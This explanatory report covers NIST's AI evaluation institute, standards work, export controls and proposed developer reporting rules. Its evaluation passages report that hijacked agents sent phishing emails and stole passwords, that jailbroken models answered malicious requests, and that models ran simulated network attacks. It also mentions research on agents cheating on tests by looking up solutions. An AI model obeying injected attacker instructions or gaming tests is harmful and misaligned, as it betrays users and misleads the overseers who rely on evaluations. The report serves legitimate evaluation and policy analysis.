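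- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests. The figure for the American models was 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

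Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

The scores are less one-sided than Lutnick's summary. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, includes these models' results on eight of the benchmarks.

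| Benchmark (percentage correct) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
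| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was far behind in cybersecurity, but on general knowledge it was about one percentage point behind the best American model, and it beat Opus 4 on the science benchmark and both mathematics benchmarks. It also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. gpt-oss was the only American model in the study that anyone could download, so it was the most direct alternative for a company that wanted to run a model on its own machines.

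Another reason for caution about the study is that it did not include V3.2, a newer model that DeepSeek released the same week. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) called its absence crucial. However, the institute could hardly have tested a model that was not yet out, and any test of a fast-moving company's products will soon be out of date.

The security results have a more serious limitation. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* pointed out that the institute ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through the company's own service. A company can add filters to its service that a downloaded model lacks. The results therefore apply best to firms that build products on the downloaded model, for whom they are still alarming, and may not hold for people who use DeepSeek's app.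 A difference as large as 94% to 8% is unlikely to come from the setup alone.

Calling a model "dangerous" also blurs two different problems. A model that an attacker can easily hijack is badly protected, but its maker did not necessarily design it to spy on anyone. The institute had orders to look for backdoors in Chinese models, but none of the main findings that NIST listed was a backdoor. The test for political narratives was also one-sided, since it measured only how often models repeated the Chinese government's claims. That follows from the institute's instructions to look for foreign influence, but the result cannot show that American models are politically neutral in general.

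NIST has not published a direct reply to these objections, but its later reports address some of them. The institute now explains how it hosts each model and says it commits to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

### Later tests of Chinese models

In November 2025 the institute tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics benchmark, slightly more than GPT-5, but remained well behind on cyber. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% in English. A month after release, it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

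The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026. The institute used nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of about two months. NIST attributed the difference to the choice of tests. V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked and worse on some others, including two with private questions. On PortBench it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

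The institute committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is good evidence that it didn't choose the tests that made the Chinese model look worst. But the eight-month figure still depends on how the institute weights the tests. It gives each of the five fields equal weight, and for V4 Pro two of those fields, cyber and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each. Those two benchmarks therefore account for two-fifths of the result, and V4 Pro did badly on both. Its cyber score was also partly an estimate, because the institute had run only some of the tasks. Other equally reasonable weights could have produced a noticeably smaller gap.

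The report partly reversed the 2025 finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The institute published this result even though it fit poorly with Lutnick's earlier claims, which suggests that its staff still had some independence in reporting their measurements.

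Since the summer of 2026, the reports have focused more on cyber. The British institute, AISI, reported that in its own tests GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which matches the American institute's finding. The result is more credible because two government teams reached it separately.

In July the two institutes worked together on Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model. They published their findings on July 23, after the company had launched the model but before the date by which it planned to release the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of exploit, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. (The institute's own report two weeks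 earlier had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so small differences between reports mean little.)

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They added that a real attack would be harder because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that the designers had made sure existed.

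The most recent model report in NIST's listing is on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026. Z.ai had warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it chose to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

These reports suggest that the gap between Chinese and American models is real but smaller than Lutnick claimed, and that it may be narrowing. In May 2026 the institute estimated that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind, and it later found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier. The two-month difference is weak evidence of a trend, because the models and some of the tests changed between the two evaluations.

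### Work with Scale AI and the General Services Administration

The institute also relies on outside partners to build tests. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026, came out of a research agreement that the company and the institute announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Most earlier chemistry tests used openly harmful requests, which models can learn to recognize and refuse. DualChem instead asks about ordinary techniques, such as how to make a particular molecule. Experts wrote or selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

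Scale found that models typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. FedScoop reported that the researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale had expected one. Models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'.

These results do not yet show how much more a would-be poisoner could do with a model than without one, which researchers call "uplift". Measuring uplift properly requires people to attempt a task with and without the model, whereas DualChem scores only the model's answers. A correct answer may add little if the same information is in a textbook. A private question set is still valuable to the government because developers cannot train on it, but outside researchers cannot check the questions.

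The institute has a similar research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data and AI models without exposing them. In this kind of testing, developers do not want to share their models and the government does not want to share its most sensitive questions. OpenMined's methods could help with this basic problem.

In the first half of 2026, the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. According to NIST, the memorandum covers evaluation of AI during procurement for USAi, a GSA platform on which federal employees can use models from several companies. The agreement could give the institute's findings more practical effect, because the GSA can decide not to buy a model that tests badly, which gives companies that want government customers a reason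 to care about the results. The effect will depend on whether the GSA actually turns products down.

### What the Information Technology Laboratory tests

The Information Technology Laboratory has run technology evaluations for decades, on subjects such as face recognition, speech and text search. In its face recognition tests, companies submit their software, the laboratory's staff run it on images the companies have not seen, and NIST publishes the results for each product by name. Government buyers use these results to compare products.

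The laboratory mainly tests how well a system does its job, while the institute mainly tests how people could misuse a powerful general-purpose model or what an attacker could make it do. As a result, a company that enters a face recognition test expects NIST to publish its score, while a company that gives the institute an unreleased model expects the results to stay confidential.

In July 2026 NIST extended the older approach with a platform called AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Exclusive data helps with the same problem that PortBench addresses, since a model cannot have memorized answers that its developer has never seen. A good grade would show that a model performs well in the area tested, but not that it is safe to release, and a company that advertised it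 as proof of safety would be misleading its customers.

The division is not complete. The projects NIST lists for the institute include studies of how much AI improves workers' productivity and field tests of which systems people prefer to use. Neither has much to do with national security, and the laboratory could do both. NIST also has a consortium with six groups working on AI measurement and evaluation, and their work overlaps with that of both offices. A news report that "NIST tested" a model could therefore refer to either kind of evaluation.

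## Standards and guidelines: the institute and the rest of NIST

A model's test score is of little use unless people know how the testers got it and how it compares with other scores. NIST therefore publishes advice on how to measure AI systems and manage their risks, and helps private standards bodies with the same work. The institute writes some of this material, but the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) has worked on it for longer and still does most of the work on standards.

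### Methods, guidelines, standards and regulations

Officials and reporters often use the word "standards" for four kinds of text that have very different effects.

A measurement method is a procedure for producing a number and stating how uncertain it is. For example, NIST AI 800-3, a report from early 2026, describes a statistical technique that uses a model's benchmark score to estimate how well the model would do on similar questions outside the benchmark.

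Guidelines are NIST's own advice. Its best-known guideline on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which explains how organizations can find and reduce the risks of AI systems they build or use.

A voluntary standard comes from a standards body. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international bodies published in December 2023, lists what a company needs to manage its AI systems responsibly, such as impact assessments and internal audits. A company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, and other companies can ignore the standard.

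Only a regulation binds people by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing rules for advanced AI chips are an example.

### How private bodies write a standard

In the United States, private organizations write most standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a nonprofit founded in 1918, accredits more than 200 organizations that write them, including the engineers' association IEEE, and checks that they follow fair procedures. ANSI does not write standards itself.

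The process usually starts when a company, agency or professional group proposes a topic. The accredited organization forms a committee in which no single interest may dominate. The committee writes a draft, votes on it and invites public comments. It must consider every objection, and people who think it broke the rules can appeal. Approval requires broad agreement but not unanimity. ANSI also has a policy on patents that users of a standard would need to license.

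NIST staff take part in these committees as technical experts and have no veto. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from such bodies where practical, instead of writing their own, and makes NIST responsible for coordinating this.

International AI standards mostly come from a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States. An American committee of companies, agencies and other groups first agrees on the country's position. The international members then decide whether to start a project, and experts from several countries write the text. After at least one round of national comments, the members vote on a draft.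 It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years.

These rules limit how well the institute can carry out one of its six duties, to work for American dominance of international AI standards. The United States has one vote, the same as China, and the American companies on the national committee may not agree with each other or with the government. A country gains influence mainly by sending good experts to the meetings and proposing text that others will accept. The effort is worthwhile partly because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards.

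NIST is trying to speed up the development of AI standards with what it calls "zero drafts". NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* defines these as preliminary drafts of standards, based on contributions from interested groups and as thorough as possible, that NIST will submit to the private standards process. By March 2026 NIST had released outlines of two, one on testing AI systems and the other on documenting datasets and models. A standards body can rewrite or reject a zero draft. But committees tend to keep much of the text they start from, so NIST may have more influence by supplying the first version than it would have as one member among many.

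It is also hard to tell whether a standard does any good. Lane (2025) addresses this problem in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, a paper written for NIST. A NIST report on the same question lists the goals of AI standards as promoting innovation and competition, minimizing harm and building public trust. The report only outlines a possible way to check whether a standard meets those goals, so the case for AI standards still rests more on experience in other industries than on direct evidence.

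### Who writes what inside NIST

In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed separate priorities for ITL and the institute. ITL's priorities include changing how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems and positioning the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". The institute's priorities are to spread American AI at home, create favorable conditions for it abroad, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. None of these five priorities mentions standards, although the institute's name has included the word since June 2025.

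ITL is responsible for the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress required in the 2020 act and NIST published in January 2023. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. The hospital governs the risk by deciding who is responsible for the system. It maps the risk by working out which patients the software will affect and what happens if the software misses a case. It then measures how often the software is wrong about the hospital's own patients, and manages the risk by deciding whether to use the software, when doctors should overrule it and when to switch it off. The framework has no passing score, so two hospitals could follow it carefully and make opposite decisions.

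NIST added a companion on generative AI in July 2024, as Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) records. Under the AI Action Plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In March 2026 NIST listed the revised framework among its future work. The four functions do not depend on those references, so the basic method could remain unchanged.

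ITL also handles most of NIST's work on AI and cybersecurity. It is developing a profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing an organization's AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and stopping attacks that use AI. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and defines the terms for them, with a new focus on agents. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. The public can comment on it until December 18.

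The institute writes mainly about misuse, evaluation and agents. The table shows the main texts from both offices.

| Text | Office | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI 100-1) | ITL | Managing the risks of AI in any organization | Published January 2023; revision planned |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | ITL | Applying the framework to generative AI | Published July 2024 |
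| NIST AI 800-1 | The institute | Preventing the misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | The institute | Running automated benchmarks | First draft; comments closed March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | The institute | Statistics for evaluations | Published early 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-4 | The institute | Monitoring AI systems in use | Published early 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | ITL | Types of attack on AI systems | Draft; comments close December 18, 2026 |
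| NIST SP 2400-801 | The institute | Measuring how much AI helps a person do a task | First draft; comments close February 22, 2027 |

Earlier editions of the report on attacks were called NIST AI 100-2, so NIST appears to have replaced its "NIST AI" series with "SP 2400" after the president's order on the term "super intelligence". Despite its number, SP 2400-801 is a new document, not a revision of AI 800-1.

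The institute and other NIST offices work on some of the same subjects. The Action Plan calls for security standards for AI data centers and names NIST, "including CAISI", among the bodies that should lead the work, along with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. NIST plans to hold a workshop, find where existing standards fall short, and then draft a baseline with optional stricter requirements.

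Both offices also work on AI incidents. NIST's cybersecurity program held a workshop in May 2026 that drew more than 400 people. The next steps include updating NIST's general guideline on responding to cyberattacks and possibly writing new material for model developers, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The institute had already joined the National Security Agency and others in October to publish advice on preparing for such incidents (NSA, 2026).

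### The misuse-risk guideline

NIST AI 800-1 shows how a guideline develops and can stall. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the secretary of commerce to produce guidelines on testing and managing the risks of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, such as by making it much easier for non-experts to build a chemical or biological weapon.

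The institute released its first draft in July 2024 and took comments until September 9. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the draft treated all such models alike. The association also wanted the institute to admit how poorly anyone could measure misuse risks, and to label its recommended practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

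The second draft came out on January 15, 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The institute added an appendix on measuring misuse risk and long appendices on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks. It also added advice for others besides developers, such as cloud providers and app stores, and adapted the text for developers of open models.

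It also gave more weight to marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what already exists. A model that repeats a library book's instructions for making a poison adds little risk, but one that corrects a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory may add a lot. This matters especially to developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Under a marginal-risk test, they have to consider only the danger the model adds, not everything a criminal might do with it.

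NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft itself, sets seven objectives for developers:

- identify how people might misuse the model;
- plan how to manage that risk;
- protect the model from theft, if necessary;
- measure the risk that comes with releasing it;
- reduce the risk before release;
- watch for misuse afterward and respond to it;
- disclose how the company manages the risk.

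Each objective comes with suggested practices, and developers may meet it however they consider appropriate. The institute warned that safeguards are often easy to get around, that tests may not predict what happens in the real world, and that some developers lack the expertise to judge a weapons risk. It also acknowledged in a footnote that, given the state of the science, some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully. This is close to what SIIA had asked for, although the institute didn't adopt the label "aspirational".

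Groups with different aims were pleased with the changes. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules for advanced AI, also found changes that matched its earlier feedback. This is some evidence that the institute took the comments seriously, though lobbying groups have a reason to exaggerate their influence.

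President Trump revoked Biden's order five days after the second draft came out. The draft kept part of its legal basis because it also cited the 2020 act and Biden's national security memorandum, but its central definition came from the revoked order. The comment period ran until March 15 as planned. NIST's list of the institute's news shows no final version since then, and the March 2026 presentation omitted AI 800-1 from its summary of the institute's guidelines. Developers can still use the draft, but they cannot tell whether the institute still endorses it.

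### Guidance on evaluation

The institute's later publications focus more on how to test models than on how companies should behave. In a post on measurement science, NIST complained that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, much less whether the measurements are valid.

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices for making results valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft is partly meant to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, which the Action Plan had asked for.

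AI 800-3, which deals with the statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions the benchmark represents. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions and would give the same answers every time. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%. But the 100 questions are only a sample, and the standard error for the larger set is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Its accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so a lead of two or three points over another model may be due only to which questions were sampled.

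For the larger set, the report recommends generalized linear mixed models. A simple version uses the same formula as the institute's ranking of models, but treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a wider population. This lets the evaluator estimate how the model would do on questions it has not been asked. The evaluator can add terms for other influences, such as a question's subject. According to ExecutiveGov, mixed models can measure uncertainty more precisely than the simpler calculations most evaluators use, provided the evaluator specifies them correctly. That condition is important because, if the benchmark is a poor sample of the tasks people care about, the method will produce a precise estimate of something other than performance on those tasks.

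AI 800-4 describes how organizations monitor AI systems after release and what difficulties they have. The institute based it on workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of the research. Monitoring can catch problems that tests before release miss, such as those that arise when customers use a product in ways its developer did not expect. The report mostly describes current practice and does not give companies a checklist.

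NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, November 24, 2026), returns to the idea of marginal risk and asks for comments on how to measure uplift. The usual method is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign them to two groups. One group attempts a task with the model and ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the other uses only the ordinary tools. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average results.

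*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) examines the problems of running such trials and possible solutions. One obvious problem is the number of participants needed. If 20% of people can do a task without the model and 30% can with it, researchers need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories can find that many suitable volunteers for a biology experiment. Researchers also cannot ethically ask people to make a real weapon, so they must choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

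A common method would make results from different companies easier to compare. Developers now decide for themselves whom to recruit and what the comparison group may use, and either choice can make a model look more or less dangerous.

### Agents

NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to NIST, the initiative is meant to ensure that people can adopt agents with confidence and that agents act securely on their users' behalf and work with one another. For example, a company whose agent orders supplies from another company's agent needs to know whom the other agent represents, what it has permission to do and whether the two systems can exchange information.

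The initiative has three parts: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open protocols for agent communication, and researching security and identity. The institute runs it with ITL, whose cybersecurity staff work on how an agent can prove its identity and permissions.

The institute also asked the public how to secure agents. Its questions covered threats specific to agents, ways to measure agents' security, and ways to limit and monitor their access to other systems. It received about 400 responses. The institute also held a workshop on classifying the tools that agents use and published research on how agents cheat on tests, for example by looking up solutions online.

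Despite the initiative's name, most of its early work was research and consultation. In March 2026 NIST still listed the institute's guidelines on agent security as "upcoming". The same list included a guideline to help developers prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers.

### The consortium

NIST also draws on outside experts through its consortium, originally called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which began work in early 2024. Its first five working groups covered managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security.

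On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. The change followed a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, which FedScoop described as part of a continuing trend away from safety. The new consortium has six task groups:

- one writes a zero draft on how to test whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its purpose;
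- one develops tools for ARIA, an ITL program that assesses the risks and effects of AI systems;
- one identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation;
- one works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office, on the weaknesses of language models used for intelligence analysis;
- one designs templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests;
- one shares methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks.

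The last group restarts one from the old consortium, so NIST kept at least one safety subject when it dropped the word "safety". The intelligence group's full title includes "Bias Effects", and one of its subjects is misinformation, a word that the Action Plan would remove from the Risk Management Framework. Studying misinformation seems to be acceptable when it is treated as a technical fault that could mislead an intelligence analyst.

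Any organization with relevant expertise, including a foreign one, can apply to join the consortium, but individuals cannot. Under the amended research agreement they sign, members may describe the consortium in public only with a paragraph that NIST has written. They may repost NIST's announcements, but must send NIST any outside article about the consortium for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from advertising membership as a government endorsement, and the set paragraph states that the consortium does not evaluate commercial products. But these restrictions also make it hard for members to criticize the consortium's work publicly.

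In July NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August, more than two and a half years after they first began.

### Work abroad

The institute also works with similar bodies in other countries. In November 2024 the Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wanted to compare testing methods so that results from one country would be meaningful in another. For the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial test on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 to show how small differences in procedure can change a score.

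In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute and the consortium also dropped "safety" from their names. The new name fits much of what the network does. It has since published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation, which NIST also announced. The network is not a standards body, and its members do not have to follow anything it publishes. But agreement among them can shape what their countries' experts later propose at ISO and IEC.

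The International Trade Administration (ITA), another Commerce agency, helps American companies sell abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a program to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications. The ITA's *National SI Center* (2026) announces a new center that will serve as the "primary national gateway" for exporting the technology.

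The ITA's work depends on standards, though it does not write them or test models. A foreign customer whose national rules follow an international standard will want products that meet it, and American products are more likely to comply without expensive changes if American experts helped write the standard. Companies still need licenses from the Bureau of Industry and Security to export controlled chips. Other governments could also become suspicious of the institute's advice on measuring AI risks, because the Commerce Department is trying to sell them AI.

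### When a voluntary text becomes binding

Another body with legal power can require people to follow a NIST guideline, or reward them for doing so.

Government contracts are the most direct way to make a NIST guideline binding. NIST SP 800-171 is a guideline for protecting sensitive federal information on companies' computers. The Pentagon writes it into its contracts, so a contractor that ignores it breaches the contract. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements, including those in the guideline. The company had reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. Its consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report.

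That case was about ordinary cybersecurity, but the same approach would work for AI without giving the institute any new powers. The General Services Administration, which already has an agreement with the institute on evaluating AI before purchase, could require companies to follow one of the institute's guidelines in order to sell models to federal agencies.

A state can also write a guideline into law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $200,000 per violation. The act does not require companies to use NIST's Generative AI Profile, but a company has a defense if it finds the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the profile or another recognized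 framework.

The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change what counts as compliance in Texas without a vote in the state legislature. One of the twelve risks in the current profile concerns the spread of false information, the kind of subject the Action Plan told NIST to remove from the main framework. If NIST also removes that risk from the profile, companies in Texas could ignore it and still qualify for the defense.

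## Export controls and compulsory reporting: the Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can forbid companies to export an item without a license, order them to answer questions, and punish those that disobey. The institute has none of these powers. BIS gets its power over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it applies through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

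A person who willfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, or bar a company from exporting. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

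BIS also has far more money than the institute. In 2026 it asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million (S&P Global, 2026). Even $122 million is about twelve times the institute's $10 million.

### How an export control works

Suppose an American distributor wants to ship 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to a data center in Malaysia.

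The distributor first has to classify the item. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090 of BIS's list of controlled items. The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A data center chip needs a license for some destinations once its TPP reaches 4,800.

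Whether an exporter needs a license then depends on the destination. Exporters have needed one to send such chips to China since 2022. On November 19, 2026, BIS extended the requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying American-owned users in those five countries, which exporters must report to BIS.

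The distributor must also find out who will use the chips. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license if the user or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a third country. An exporter therefore needs a license to ship them to a Chinese company's Malaysian branch. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, and exporters need a license to sell them items that others can buy freely.

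If the sale needs a license, the distributor applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS used to presume that it would refuse applications to send these chips to China. In January 2026 it began judging some of them case by case, including those for the H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including that American buyers have enough supply, that an independent American tester has checked the chips, and that the seller has safeguards against misuse by remote customers. The institute has no part in that testing, which concerns hardware.

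The last step is enforcement, in which BIS agents can investigate a suspicious sale and send the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. How much they do depends partly on politics. As of July 2026, BIS had not added a company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. The administration also withdrew a planned rule on AI chip exports in March. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration (Freifeld 2026).

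BIS can require a company to get a license for a particular export without first writing a public rule. It does so by privately sending the company an "is informed" letter. In August 2022 it used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and it published a general rule two months later.

### Renting chips from abroad

Instead of importing a chip, a Chinese company can rent time on one in Malaysia over the internet. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this gap.

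A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. The distributor's 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so a data center that rented all of them to a Chinese company would exceed the threshold. An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips among several sites that work as one system, and the rule also applies if the data center takes on a large Chinese customer later. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

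BIS took comments on the rule as it came into force and may still change the details. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to dispute.

BIS attached the license requirement to the chips and did not treat each rental as an export, which affects what it can do about AI models. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access directly. Its passage suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

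The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to say this in a press release, and it suggests that BIS wanted others to answer for the rule. The announcement does not mention the AI Safety Institute.

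### The proposal to make developers report

BIS can also demand information under the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to use this power on AI developers, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the plan as a mandatory reporting requirement on the development, training and testing of powerful models. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an American company would have to notify BIS each quarter if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

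- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring a computing cluster that can do more than 10²⁰ operations per second and whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

BIS would then send the company questions about its training plans, its protection against theft, who held the model's weights (trained parameters), and its red-teaming results. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, adds that companies would in some cases have to affirm each quarter that they had nothing to report.

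An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common estimate of the total for training a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Each weight takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

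C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is 38% of the threshold, so Meta would not have had to report this training run. The run would have reached the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens. A cluster just at the second threshold could do 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days at full speed. Real training runs are much less efficient and would take perhaps a month.

A company can calculate how many operations training will take before it starts, but the number is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing, and a small model with the right training data could help a poisoner more than a large general one. The institute's tests measure dangerous abilities directly, but they can only be run once a model exists.

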